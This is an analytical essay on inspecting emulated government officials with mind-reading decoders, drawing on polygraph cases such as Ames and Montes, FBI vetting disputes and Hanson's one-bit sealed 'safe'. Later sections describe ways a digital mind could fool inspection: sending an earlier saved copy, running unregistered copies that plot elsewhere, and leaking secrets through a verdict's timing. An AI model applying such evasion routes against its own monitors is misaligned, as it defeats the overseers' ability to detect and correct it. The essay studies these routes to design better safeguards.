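Keeton and colleagues studied the extension of polygraph testing to people convicted of terrorist offences, which began in June 2021. Over two years, 39 people completed 88 tests. Examiners judged 31 results deceptive and recorded disclosures in 63 tests, 41 of which led to no formal action. Probation staff thought testing improved honesty and compliance, but most of the eight offenders who answered a survey said it had changed neither. With so few people to study, the researchers could not measure whether testing reduced offending.

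Parallel Parliament's *Domestic Abuse* describes the government's randomised trial among high-risk domestic abusers in four probation regions. Only one group would take tests, and researchers would compare the groups' compliance, returns to prison and reoffending. This design could measure deterrence because random assignment removes the hidden differences between areas that complicated the earlier evaluation. The tested group would still receive more attention, so returns to prison would remain hard to interpret.

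The government's case for testing rests largely on disclosures. The *Mandatory polygraph tests factsheet* cites "considerable evidence" of efficacy with sex offenders, and reports that two-thirds of more than 7,000 tests led to significant disclosures. It also describes a man who denied any contact with children and failed the question. When he got home, police were waiting there, and three young boys and another adult were already inside. The test exposed him, but he had broken his conditions even though he knew he had to take the tests. Testing remains official policy. The prison and probation service (HMPPS) reissued its *Polygraph Examinations Policy Framework* (2021), which covers sexual and terrorist offenders, in January 2026.

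The offenders' results apply only in part to emulated officials. An official may have more to lose than a man on supervised release, and more to gain. She might also admit more before an inspection if she thought a complete record would expose her anyway. Copies would allow a better experiment than any of these studies. Researchers could put consenting copies of one person in identical simulated offices, tell only some of them to expect inspection, and count abuses from a log of their actions rather than from their admissions. But copies that suspected a simulation might behave well in both groups, which would make inspection look less effective than it is.

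### What else inspection would deter

Inspection may also discourage acts that the public wants. Someone who leaks evidence of wrongdoing usually gains little beyond the satisfaction of having done right. If inspectors ask about leaks, the deterrence condition implies that even a poor test could deter her, while a minister offered a large enough bribe would go ahead. The reference version avoids this by asking only about abuse of power, provided nobody redefines unauthorised disclosure as abuse. Honest people may also stay away from office. The Council warns that polygraph screening could drive away people with scarce and valuable skills, and these people have the best alternatives.

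Inspection could also affect how officials who stay in office make decisions. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat distinguishes between showing the public the results of an expert's decision and showing it the decision itself. An expert judged on results is rewarded for getting them right, while one judged on the decision can be rewarded for doing what people expect a capable expert to do, even if her own information favors a different choice.

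In a simple example, an official must choose between a familiar policy and an unusual one, and the familiar one is right 60 percent of the time. Half of all officials are able and always see which policy is right. The other half are mediocre, and their impressions are no better than a coin toss. Nobody, including the official, knows which kind she is. If all officials follow their impressions, able ones choose the unusual policy 40 percent of the time and mediocre ones 50 percent. An observer who sees only the choice will therefore estimate a 44 percent chance that an official is able if she chose the unusual policy and a 55 percent chance if she chose the familiar one.

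Now suppose her impression favours the unusual policy. On these figures the impression will be right two times in three, but choosing the familiar policy would make her look better. She would not be tempted to do so if the inspector could see the results before judging her, because in this example only mediocre officials are ever wrong. But a pension reform may take decades to succeed or fail, and an inspector would judge her every year.

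Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Prat later studied a real case of such observation. The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee had recorded its meetings for years, but most members did not know that the transcripts survived. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the committee agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. The researchers used software to identify the topics each speaker raised, and compared members before and after the change. They expected newcomers to react most because they still had reputations to make.

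The researchers found signs of both better preparation and conformity. After the change, newcomers brought more data and a wider range of topics to the discussion of the economy, but engaged less in the policy debate that followed. Newcomers also became more influential, as measured by how far other members later took up the topics they had raised. This suggests that the gain from preparation outweighed the loss from conformity. The study is evidence in favour of observation, and it comes from real officials with real power. But the committee knew that readers would see only its words, five years later, and no reader could suspend a member for them.

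An emulated official would expect an inspector to see much more, and sooner. In principle this could cure the conformism Prat describes, since an inspector who read her reasons would see that she had thought the unusual policy better but rejected it to protect her reputation. But this would require someone to judge the quality of her reasoning, and the inspectors in the reference version look only for abuse.

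The readout would also include an official's first reactions, bad ideas and rejected options. Suppose that an honest minister wants to know whether emergency powers would allow a government to postpone an election, so that she can close the loophole. If studying the question raises her chance of a false alarm from 16 to 20 percent, her expected loss rises by 0.04*L*, where *L* is her loss from a false alarm. The public gets most of the benefit of her work, so she may decide to leave the loophole alone. Inspection is meant to put similar pressure on an official who plans to use the loophole, but he would weigh that pressure against a private gain.

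Committee members who want to speak freely can talk before the meeting, but an emulated official whose states are all recorded has nowhere else to think. She could, however, ask an aide outside the scheme to do some of her thinking. Her record would then look cleaner, and the inspector would know less about how she reached her decisions. If inspectors kept only her responses to specific questions and deleted the rest, she could think more freely, but they would miss anything the questions didn't reveal.

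## Whether inspection would select for skilled concealment

Inspection would change who holds power as well as how officials behave. It would remove some abusers but leave in office those it could not detect, and the public would trust them more each time they passed.

### Spies who passed

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow between April 1985 and his arrest by the FBI in February 1994. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) does not portray him as highly skilled at concealment. In his May 1986 test, Ames reacted to a question about whether a foreign service had ever tried to recruit him. He explained that he worked on Soviet cases, that a recent defector might have told the Soviets about him, and that he was worried about being approached in Rome, his next posting. The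 examiner repeated the questions, saw no reaction and passed him as "bright [and] direct". When the FBI examined the charts in 1993, it concluded that nobody had resolved the first reaction. It also saw signs of deception on questions about leaking secrets.

In April 1991 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer spying for the KGB, reacted to a polygraph question about hiding contacts with foreigners. After several hours the examiner stopped and asked him to come back. Four days later he passed with a different examiner. CIA investigators had just collected remarks from colleagues about his spending, including a house worth over half a million dollars that he had reportedly bought for cash. Nobody gave the examiners these findings, and they asked only routine questions about money. Ames said the KGB had never trained him for the test.

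Former CIA examiners blamed the failures on colleagues who had been too friendly, which left Ames unafraid of detection and made his reactions mean little. A decoder that read what an official remembers or intends would not depend on fear. But the polygraph registered a reaction both times, and examiners then accepted an explanation or a retest. Inspectors of an emulated minister would also have to decide what a flagged answer meant, and she might explain it as plausibly as Ames did.

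Ames said that passing the 1986 polygraph gave him confidence. Passing again in 1991 made investigators less suspicious, and together with a misleading report that his wife's family was rich, it led them to put his case on hold that autumn. A few years earlier they had investigated another employee who spent more than his or her salary and had trouble with polygraph tests. The money turned out to come from a spouse's inheritance, but the CIA still removed the employee from sensitive operations. The inquiry occupied the only investigator on the case for a year.

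Bank records finally exposed Ames. In 1992 investigators found that many of his deposits matched his meetings with a Soviet embassy official. Between 1985 and 1993 he spent at least $1.4 million, about four times his take-home pay.

The same check would probably have missed Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency who spied for Cuba for more than 16 years. Cuba's intelligence service usually recruited people through their beliefs rather than with money, and Montes was angry about American policy in Nicaragua. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) has a section headed "Montes Encounters and Beats the Polygraph", though the published version withholds the details. Her supervisors gave her the highest ratings, and the Director of Central Intelligence gave her one of his highest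 awards. When a colleague reported his suspicions in 1996, a security agent interviewed her and could not substantiate them.

Two famous cases cannot show how often spies pass, because they leave out spies who fail or never apply. The inspector general found that four other spies, including Jonathan Pollard, would not have applied for a post that required a polygraph test, because they feared it would expose them. Montes knew when she applied in 1985 that her agency did not test applicants. Requiring a test therefore deters some spies from applying, but mainly those who expect to fail. The National Research Council was also concerned that people can learn to defeat the polygraph, and thought that those who pose major security threats had the strongest incentives and the most resources to do so.

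Inspectors of emulated officials could recheck old evidence, a protection that was mostly missing in these cases. After Montes's arrest, the inspector general recommended that the Defense Department keep polygraph charts for at least 35 years, since her agency had not kept its charts permanently. An archive of an emulation's states would be much more useful than a chart, because inspectors could reread it with every later decoder. An official who passed this year would still risk being caught by decoders developed over the next 20 years. That risk would not deter an abuser who expected to control the archive by then.

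### People who believe what they say

A liar may give herself away because she knows that she is lying. In 2011 the psychologist William von Hippel and the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. Someone who has convinced herself shows no signs of conscious deceit and is spared the effort of keeping track of two versions of events. If the truth comes out, others may also punish her less because she seems to have made an honest mistake. One way to deceive herself is to stop looking for evidence once what she has found suits her.

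Robin Hanson makes a similar argument about everyday life in the interview *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (Wiblin and Harris 2018). He compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, who explains decisions someone else made and tries to head off accusations of breaking the rules. He says people's awareness of their motives varies. They may be candid about them in a bar or with a lover, but less so on a public stage, and they resist most on subjects they hold sacred. An inspection for high office would be a very public stage, and many officials would find it hard to doubt their own devotion to public service.

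Hanson infers hidden motives from behavior that the official story doesn't explain. For example, the last year of college raises pay about three times as much as other years, although students don't learn more in it, so he concludes that education is mainly a way to show off ability. This may be true of students in general, but it doesn't reveal what any one student believes, and an inspector has to judge one person at a time.

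A decoder trained on known lies should find nothing in a self-deceived official, because she is not lying. Other methods might do better. A hidden motive can affect her decisions only through states of her brain, so replaying a decision without a fact she claims to ignore might show whether that fact influenced her. The log would also show what she avoided finding out. Suppose a minister reads most suppliers' audits in full, but for six years opens only the first page of any audit of her brother's firm. An inspector could notice this pattern without decoding her thoughts.

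An emulated official who avoids reading about a relative's firm may never form the thought that the firm is cheating. An inspector would have to decide whether she had done anything wrong, and a rule against knowingly favouring relatives would not cover her. Self-deception could therefore still help an emulation pass an inspection of its beliefs, though it would be a weaker defence against an inspection of its conduct. Legislators could close more of the gap by making it an offence for officials to avoid information they have a duty to read.

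### Officials who change

An official may also pass inspection because she only becomes an abuser later. Ames passed his first CIA polygraph test in 1962 and began spying 23 years later. Robert Hanssen began spying in 1979, three years after he joined the FBI, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007). As far as anyone knows, a perfect reading of either man's mind on the day he was hired would have found no intention to spy. An accurate test of applicants could have caught Montes, however, because the Cubans had recruited her before she applied to her agency.

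Ames went from a small betrayal to a much larger one within about two months. After the KGB paid him $50,000, he handed over documents in June 1985 that identified more than ten of the most important American sources. Nobody had asked him to or promised him more money. He later admitted that he had partly wanted to eliminate the sources best placed to expose him. Annual inspections could easily have fallen just before the first payment and then after most of the damage was done.

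Failing an inspection can also make people disloyal. In 1983 the CIA dismissed Edward Lee Howard, a trainee who knew the details of its operations in Moscow, after he made damaging admissions in a polygraph test. He grew bitter and, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, decided late in 1984 to retaliate by betraying several operations to the KGB. His betrayal made Ames harder to find, because the CIA at first blamed Howard for losses that Ames had caused. If inspectors suspended many honest officials, a few of them might use their inside knowledge to retaliate as Howard did.

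With emulations, the hardest of these problems to solve is probably that officials can change after appointment. An emulation that never retired would have far longer to change than any human official, and abuse could begin the day after an inspection.

Emulation also lets an inspector compare an official with her earlier self, which is impossible with a living person. The inspector could load the state saved on the day of her appointment and ask both versions the same questions. If the earlier version would never postpone an election and the present one would do so in an emergency, she has changed. The inspector would still have to find out why, because the official might have learned something about emergencies during five years in office or might have become reluctant to leave.

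### A thousand candidates

A small model shows how these people would accumulate. Suppose 1,000 emulations apply for office: 900 honest candidates, 80 ordinary abusers and 20 skilled concealers. At the Council's suspicious threshold, honest candidates pass 84 percent of the time and ordinary abusers 20 percent. Suppose also that the concealers pass 90 percent of the time, more often than honest candidates, perhaps because accusations don't upset them. The number of concealers and their pass rate are invented, since nobody has measured either.

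One inspection passes 756 honest candidates, 16 ordinary abusers and 18 concealers. Abusers fall from 10 percent of all candidates to 4.3 percent of those who pass, but concealers rise from 20 percent of the abusers to 53 percent. The table shows the results of further rounds for the same candidates, assuming that each round's errors are independent and that nobody who fails returns.

| Rounds | Honest | Ordinary abusers | Concealers | Abusers' share of all | Concealers' share of abusers |
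|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 80 | 20 | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 756 | 16 | 18 | 4.3% | 53% |
| 3 | 533 | 0.6 | 14.6 | 2.8% | 96% |
| 5 | 376 | 0.03 | 11.8 | 3.0% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 157 | 0.00001 | 7.0 | 4.2% | over 99.9% |

Most of the benefit comes in the first round. After three rounds, almost no ordinary abusers are left. From then on, each inspection removes a larger share of the honest candidates than of the concealers, so the abusers' share begins to rise. After 24 rounds it would be above 10 percent again, with only about 15 of the 1,000 candidates remaining.

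This later damage depends on honest people losing their posts permanently. If the reference version's investigation reinstated every honest official and removed every abuser who failed, abusers would make up only 1.3 percent after five rounds. If the decoder repeated its errors on the same people, the shares would stay at 4.3 and 53 percent in further rounds.

How much the mixture matters depends on what each kind of abuser would do with power. A government that fills 100 offices without inspection appoints, on average, eight ordinary abusers and two concealers. After one inspection, it appoints two ordinary abusers and 2.3 concealers. Because this means six fewer ordinary abusers and 0.3 more concealers, inspection does more harm than good only if a concealer is more than about 21 times as harmful as an ordinary abuser. After five rounds, that threshold falls to about eight times.

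A ratio of 21 seems high for a human civil service. It might not be high among emulated officials, since one abuser might rig a few tenders while another used the police to stay in power permanently. There is no evidence that officials who are better at passing inspections are more likely to want to do the worst things, but an official with a large plan has more reason to prepare for an inspection than one who takes occasional bribes.

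### When inspection would backfire

If inspection doesn't change who applies, it raises the abusers' share of office-holders only when abusers as a group pass more often than honest people. In the example, abusers pass 34 percent of the time and honest people 84 percent. At the same pass rates, concealers would have to make up more than 91 percent of all abusers for a single inspection to raise the abusers' share. They are unlikely to start at that level, but in the table they reach it after three rounds.

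Inspectors would have trouble noticing that the test had stopped finding abusers, because they would not know which officials were abusers. They would see the proportion passing rise from 79 percent in the first round to 84 percent in the fourth, and might conclude that the scheme was cleaning up the government. At that point, switching to audits or to a decoder that made different mistakes would work better than repeating the same inspection.

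Honest people might also refuse to apply. If about 60 percent of the honest candidates in the example withdrew and no abuser did, abusers would again make up 10 percent of those who passed. That combination is unlikely because ordinary abusers have more to fear from an inspection than honest people do. The four spies who would have avoided polygraph posts are some evidence of this. If half of the ordinary abusers also withdrew, nearly 70 percent of the honest candidates would have to withdraw before abusers made up more than 10 percent of those who passed.

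Concealers have the least reason to avoid applying for office. Suppose that 30 percent of honest candidates and half of ordinary abusers withdraw, while every concealer applies. Abusers then make up 4.7 percent of those who pass inspection, still less than half their original share, but more than two-thirds of those abusers are concealers. Moderate withdrawal would therefore mostly change the kind of abuser who reaches office. It could also lower the quality of honest officials, an effect this model does not include.

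A more realistic danger is that other checks will be relaxed. Suppose there are ten abusers in 100 offices and auditors catch 80 percent of them, so two escape. Inspection reduces the ten to 4.3, but if auditors then trust the inspectors and their own success rate falls below 54 percent, more than two escape. If auditors caught only half of abusers to begin with, five would escape without inspection, so inspection would leave fewer undetected even if auditing stopped altogether. Relaxing audits is therefore most dangerous in a government that already audits well.

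In the Ames inquiry, a pass weakened another check, and some agencies relax checks after a pass by design. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, the CIA could give an applicant with "clean" polygraph charts temporary access to secrets before it had finished the background investigation. This saves time and is sensible if the test is accurate, but it gives a skilled concealer access before anybody has spoken to his former colleagues or looked at his bank account.

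### Blushers and mimics

Some honest people might welcome inspection. The economist Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, points out that a blush may embarrass a liar, but that being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage where trust matters. Many ventures require people to commit to something that will look unattractive later, such as dividing the profits fairly when nobody is checking. A person with a conscience can make that promise credibly, which a purely self-interested person cannot, and so gets more opportunities, provided that others can recognise the conscience. In Frank's model, tastes develop according to how well they solve such commitment problems.

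Mimics can profit by appearing to have a conscience. If recognising them were free and certain, nobody would deal with them and they would disappear. When recognising them has a cost, some survive. Suppose, using invented figures, that a partnership is worth 100 to an honest person if the partner is also honest, and nothing if the partner is a mimic. For a cost of 10, she can inspect possible partners and be sure of finding an honest one. If *h* is the share of honest people, she expects 100*h* without inspecting and 90 if she inspects, so inspecting is worthwhile only when *h* is below 90 percent.

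When more than 90 percent of the population is honest, inspection no longer seems worthwhile and people stop doing it, so mimics exploit them and dishonesty spreads. When the share falls below 90 percent, everyone inspects and the mimics find no partners. The population therefore settles at about 90 percent honest, and inspection never eliminates the mimics. A legislature might similarly cut the inspectors' budget after ten years without a scandal.

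Emulation could make inspection much cheaper. If the cost in the example fell from 10 to 1, the population would settle at about 99 percent honest, assuming that mimics always fail inspection. But if mimics passed 90 percent of the time and honest people 84 percent, a partner who had passed would be slightly less likely to be honest than one chosen at random, and inspection would not be worth having even if it were free. Cheaper inspection would therefore help against ordinary abusers but not skilled concealers.

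Frank's argument also weakens the case for expecting honest people to withdraw. A candidate who promised to leave after one term could let inspectors confirm that she meant it, and voters might prefer her to a rival who refused. She would have the same advantage as a known blusher. But her intention could change, unlike the lasting conscience in Frank's model. If she changed her mind in office, the inspection that helped elect her would have shown only that she was once sincere.

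### Three vetting programmes

Nobody can directly check whether the abusers who pass a vetting programme are better at concealment than those it removes, because nobody has a list of the abusers who passed. Programme records can show how many people fail, how those tested respond, and what happens to those who fail.

The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, began screening staff by polygraph in March 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the first round covered about 800 people. Congress extended the requirement to 13,000 that autumn and expanded it again the next year, although the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, had said that testing 800 would be enough. One of the department's reasons for testing was to issue interim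 security clearances faster, so here too people could gain access on the strength of a polygraph result before other checks were complete.

The laboratories employ leading scientists, and some of their staff attacked the programme's scientific basis from the start. In 2001 Congress told the department to revise the programme in light of a forthcoming National Research Council review. That review found polygraph screening too inaccurate to rely on. The American Polygraph Association, the largest professional body of examiners, replied that 80 research projects since 1980 had found accuracy between 80 and 98 percent, but conceded that most did not study screening. In October 2006 the department stopped screening applicants and employees unless it had a specific cause, and the number of people subject to testing fell from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500.

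The Energy Department's record is evidence that skilled people resisted screening, but it does not show how many withdrew, because the Congressional Research Service reports complaints and not resignations. It also does not show whether screening caught or missed any spies. The rules that replaced the old screening rules resemble the more defensible parts of the reference version. The department tests people when a counterintelligence review finds signs of trouble, when it investigates a specific incident, and in some randomly chosen cases. It does not withdraw access because of a polygraph result alone. If scientists could get Congress to reconsider a test, emulated ministers who sat in the legislature could presumably do so more easily.

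US Customs and Border Protection chose a much stricter test. Since 2013, after a series of corruption cases, the law has required it to polygraph every applicant for a law enforcement job. In January 2017 the Associated Press reported that about two-thirds of applicants were failing, more than twice the average rate at other law enforcement agencies that supplied figures. If 90 percent of applicants were suitable, at most 37 percent of the suitable ones could have passed, so a concealer who passed half the time would have done better than an honest applicant.

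The failure rate alone cannot establish that this happened, because many applicants failed after admitting to crimes or drug use, and those results were correct by the agency's rules. Inspectors of officials could avoid this uncertainty by investigating, from the beginning, random samples of both those who fail and those who pass.

A 2009 Mexican law required police officers to take "confidence" examinations, which combine a polygraph test with drug, medical and psychological tests and a check of the officer's finances. Many officers who failed kept their jobs, partly because their forces found it hard to dismiss or replace them. A test can't select for anything if failing it has no consequences. Passing didn't guarantee honesty. Iván Reyes Arzate commanded a federal police unit whose members had to pass American vetting, including polygraph tests, and he later pleaded guilty in US courts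 to crimes that involved helping drug traffickers.

The pressures on Mexican police differ from those in the model. A trafficker can threaten an honest officer's family after he has passed the test, so an officer who abuses his power may have neither concealed anything during the test nor been corrupted by power. An emulated official might be vulnerable to the same kind of pressure, since somebody could threaten a copy of it or people it cares about. Inspection would reveal the effect of such threats but would not protect the official from them. It would need police protection and secure computers for that.

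### One mind in many offices

A government that had found an official with a good inspection record would be tempted to copy it into many offices. If the inspection had wrongly passed that official, all of those offices would then be held by abusers. The copies could run the government together, without needing to hide from honest colleagues as a few abusers would.

The difference is greatest for abuses that need a majority. Suppose a government fills 100 offices from the candidates who passed one inspection in the example, and 51 officials must cooperate to cancel an election. The chance that at least 51 are abusers is practically zero if the officials are unrelated, but 4.3 percent if they are all copies of one person. If three unrelated people each supply a third of the copies, at least two must be abusers, and the chance falls to about 0.5 percent. With five people supplying 20 officials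 each, it is below 0.1 percent. These figures assume that the decoder's errors about different people are independent and that all abusers would cooperate. They suggest that limiting the number of copies per person would prevent more harm than modestly improving the decoder.

Choosing the person to copy by the length of their unbroken record of passes would make things worse. In the table, abusers make up a larger share of candidates with ten successive passes than of those with three. Nearly all the abusers with ten passes are concealers, because the test has already caught the ones it can detect. A government would do better to choose someone who had passed a few inspections of different kinds and whose conduct in office had been independently audited.

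Copies would also share the decoder's false positives. If it wrongly flagged something in the way one honest official's brain worked, it would probably flag all 100 copies at the same inspection. The government would then have to remove 100 officials at once or ignore the result, and that pressure might well lead an inspector to find a reason to pass them.

Copying helps auditors because copies start with the same motives, so evidence against one is evidence against the rest. Suppose ordinary auditors have only a 2 percent chance each year of catching any particular copy that takes bribes. If 100 copies are taking bribes independently, the auditors have an 87 percent chance of catching at least one within the year, and they can then investigate the others. Abuse that would stay hidden for decades in one official would probably come to light in months. But this works only if the copies act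 at different times. If the original had decided before copying to wait for a particular day, each copy would behave perfectly until then, and the auditors would have no earlier offence to discover.

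## Who runs the inspection and what it reveals

Inspection can deter abuse or improve the mix of officials only if the inspector asks about abuse and reports the answers truthfully. The job also gives him the means to do harm. He chooses the questions, and so decides which thoughts can disqualify an official, and he can change how many officials fail by moving the threshold. If he also keeps the readouts, he will know more about the government than its members know about one another.

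### Testing for loyalty

In Keller's imagined 2030, generals, company founders and political leaders put on a thought-reading headband at the start of the working day, and every so often they take a short quiz on Xi Jinping Thought, the official doctrine of China's leader. The routine is as dull as staff training. Too much sympathy for a foreign country alerts counter-intelligence. Mild antipathy to the leader leads to re-education, while strong antipathy, or greater fondness for some other powerful person, leads to dismissal or worse. Everybody knows this and has found ways to stay fond enough of the leader.

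Inspectors could turn a test for abuse into a loyalty test like Keller's quiz by changing the questions and retraining the decoder. The new decoder would probably be easier to build, because researchers have almost no recordings of people secretly planning to abuse an office but could collect as many as they wanted from people who openly admire or loathe a leader. A loyalty test could also work with a less accurate decoder. At the National Research Council's suspicious threshold, 16 percent of innocent people fail, and a parliament would find it hard to suspend that many honest ministers. A ruler who can replace any doubtful official with a copy of a trusted one loses little by dismissing innocent people.

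Even a legitimate question about corruption can help a bad government. Keller gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who saved over 1,000 Jewish people in the Holocaust by lying to the authorities and bribing officials. Inspectors who asked only about bribes would have found the officials he paid. Limiting inspections to abuse of power, as the reference version does, therefore protects people only where the law that defines abuse is decent.

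The commenter under the same essay who proposed testing those who seek power argues that mind reading would add little to a dictator's power, because modern governments can already keep a population from organising a revolt without it. In freer countries, the commenter says, it could keep people with bad intentions out of office. Another reader expected the United States to use it to audit candidates in public, which would tell voters more than debates do. But besides a revolt, a dictator has to fear losing power to his own generals and ministers, who are the people who take Keller's quiz.

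American agencies provide some evidence of how a screening test can drift from its original purpose in a democracy. The FBI has required applicants to take a polygraph since 1994, with standard questions about drugs, crime, foreign contacts and the handling of secrets. Marcus, in *The FBI is using lie detectors to test employee loyalty*, cites a New York Times report that the bureau had questioned dozens of its staff, and that examiners asked one senior employee about negative remarks concerning the director, Kash Patel. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FBI Director Kash Patel targets press* (2026) cites a May 2026 MS NOW report that Patel had ordered tests for more than two dozen members of his security detail and other staff after a magazine article about his conduct. Patel told the Senate, "I don't order any polygraph tests."

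The claims about loyalty questions come from unnamed sources, and the director disputes the one about his security detail. But he announced in April 2025 that the bureau would use polygraphs to find people who leaked to the press. If the sources are right, examiners went from asking about espionage to asking about criticism of the director, with the same machine. This evidence applies to emulations better than most evidence from polygraph studies, because it concerns the people who run the test.

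### Thresholds, second chances and waivers

An inspector can also favour one side without asking an improper question. If he applies the Council's suspicious threshold to 100 honest officials of one party and its friendly threshold to 100 honest officials of another, he will on average fail 16 of the first group and fewer than one of the second. He can also give a favoured abuser three attempts at the suspicious threshold and count only the best result, which lowers the chance of catching that abuser from 80 to 51 percent, assuming independent errors.

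Whoever runs the inspection could also change what counts as failing. In a letter published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026), ten Democratic senators complained that the FBI had relaxed its hiring rules. Theft from an employer reportedly no longer ruled out an applicant automatically if it had happened more than three years earlier. FBI director Kash Patel's defence was that the old requirements excluded too many qualified candidates, which may be true. But the senators noted that the bureau seemed to have changed part of its public list in February 2025, more than a year before the internal directive reported in the news. They also had to ask for the instructions given to polygraph examiners. A law on inspecting officials could prevent such unannounced changes by requiring inspectors to publish the questions, the threshold for failing and the rules on retests before anyone sits the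 test.

The simplest way to favour an official is to exempt them from inspection. ProPublica's *FBI Director Kash Patel waived polygraph tests for deputy, senior staff* (2025) reported that Patel had excused Deputy Director Dan Bongino and two other newly hired senior staff from passing the polygraph normally required for access to the most sensitive secrets. The report relied on anonymous sources and could not establish whether Bongino had taken a test. Officials said the other two had not passed theirs, while the bureau's spokesman said none of the three had failed. Bongino called the claim a "complete fabrication", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bongino slams ‘nonsensical’ report that Patel waived his FBI polygraph exam*.

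The waivers therefore remain an allegation, but the bureau's own defence is better evidence. Its spokesman first said the three were political appointees and so "not required" to take the test. Four lawyers disputed this, and the bureau's published guidelines list a polygraph among the preliminary requirements for employment. If the spokesman was right, a new agent must pass a test that the bureau's second most senior person can skip. Patel was asked in the Senate whether he or the attorney general had granted any waivers, and he answered, "I have to get back to you."

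Former officials told ProPublica that they could not recall anyone as senior as Bongino getting a top secret clearance after a waiver. One knew of just a single waiver in seven years under an earlier director, for an outside expert whose results were inconclusive. So a rule that has held for years can still depend on one person's willingness to keep it. The Pentagon may also have applied its tests unevenly. The Spokesman-Review reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened two top military officers with polygraphs and had given a senior adviser job to an aide whose own result, officials said, was inconclusive.

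### Hanson's sealed inspection

Another reader of Keller's essay predicted that rulers would refuse inspection because they know national security secrets, an excuse few employees have, and that they would not trust a publicly supplied device to keep those secrets. If they used a device they had tuned themselves, they could fake a pass.

The plea of secrecy would be partly justified, because a defence minister's readout may contain war plans. A complete saved state is even more sensitive, because whoever holds it can run it. Hanson's *Introduction* to *The Age of Em* says that emulations fear the theft of a copy of their mind more than the death of their current copy, partly because a thief could torture the stolen one. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* describes storing whole minds so that people can later consult them about future choices. A custodian with a minister's archive could question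 it to learn how she would vote next week, or what she would accept to change her vote.

Hanson proposes a device he calls a "safe". Two temporary copies go in, and only a single yes or no comes out. This lets one emulation show another that the second would agree if it knew the facts, without revealing them. He suggests that rulers could use safes to reassure wary citizens.

1. The minister and the inspector agree on one question, such as whether she has used her office for private gain since the last inspection, and on what each answer will mean.
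2. Each makes a copy. The copies enter a sealed computer whose only output can carry a yes or a no.
3. The minister's copy opens everything to the inspector's copy, including state secrets and her archived past. The inspector's copy questions her, runs the decoder and replays any decision that looks suspicious.
4. The inspector's copy sets the output, and the computer erases both copies and their working.

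The inspector outside the safe learns only the answer. He has reason to believe it because the judge inside is a copy made from him an hour ago, with the same standards and suspicions. The minister can no longer refuse inspection on grounds of secrecy, since nobody leaves the safe with her secrets and no custodian accumulates readouts. The safe also makes bribery difficult. If the minister's copy offered money for a pass, neither original would remember the deal, so nobody would pay.

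But erasing the readouts means nobody can reread them with better decoders in 20 years. The safe also doesn't make the decoder more accurate, although the inspector's copy can check a suspicious reading against the whole archive before deciding.

An inspector's answer carries weight only with people who trust him. If the minister chose him, the public learns only that her appointee is satisfied. Hanson expects favouritism within a clan, the set of all copies of one original person, to cause more trouble than family favouritism does among humans. An inspector from the minister's clan, or from one that depends on hers, would therefore be a poor choice even if he were honest. An opposition party could send its own inspector, which would give people who distrust the government an answer from someone they had reason to believe. Living citizens cannot enter a safe, so they would always have to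 rely on an emulation.

If the minister had stolen a copy of the inspector, she could also rehearse her defence on it a thousand times, then send her own copy into the session with whatever had worked best. Drawing the inspector at random from a large panel just before the session would make this much harder.

### Which copy goes into the safe

An emulated minister who is hiding a plan could send an earlier version of herself to the inspection. She might save her current state, load one from before she formed the plan, let that version pass honestly, and then restore the saved state. An identity check could pass the earlier version, because it is the same person.

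Inspectors would need to check that the copy in the safe matches the running minister. They could use a hash function, a standard cryptographic tool that turns any file into a short fingerprint, which changes if even one bit of the file changes. The computer that runs the minister could pause her and take a fingerprint, and the safe could check that its copy has the same one. This works only if someone other than the minister controls that computer. Otherwise her staff could have it run the old version, fingerprint that, and switch back afterwards. Inspectors would also need a log of every pause and restoration.

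Even a copy that matches the minister in office can mislead inspectors. She might have a second copy of herself, running elsewhere, that does all the plotting and tells her nothing until it needs her, so inspectors would find no plot in her own mind. A register of every running copy would address this, and an unregistered copy could be grounds for suspension by itself, but someone would have to search the world's computers for undeclared copies.

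### How much one bit reveals

One yes or no reveals little, but answers add up because each can halve the remaining possibilities. Twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one item among a million, so twenty about a submarine's position would be enough to find it. The answers reveal much less if a safe is always used for the same agreed question about abuse, because an expected answer carries almost no information. If 95 percent of inspections end in a pass, each result carries about 0.29 bits on average.

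That holds only if the inspector's copy answers the question it was sent to answer. A foreign agent working as an inspector could decide beforehand to answer "fail" whenever the minister is planning to devalue the currency. His copy would remember this plan, because it shares his memory up to the moment of copying, and would use its one-bit answer to leak the secret. An honest minister would then lose her office. The timing of the answer could also leak information. If the answer could come at any of a thousand distinguishable moments, its timing would add about ten bits, so the safe should always open at a fixed hour.

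Using more inspectors improves trust but leaks more information. Five inspectors who each report separately on ten occasions release up to 50 bits, enough to spell out a ten-letter word. They could instead vote inside the safe and release only the majority's verdict. One spy would then rarely control the answer, and ten inspections would release at most ten bits. But the public could no longer tell a three-to-two vote from a unanimous one.

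A single bit also gives too little information for the investigation that the reference version requires after a failure. Investigators would know that something was wrong but not where to look, and an innocent official would have no accusation to answer. Elsewhere, Hanson describes a system that reports more, in which temporary police copies study private information and report only the legal violations they find. For officials, the safe could release only a pass, or a fail with the category of abuse and the dates concerned. This would reveal more than a single bit, but only when an official fails, which is when the public has most reason to know.

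### Making a failure count

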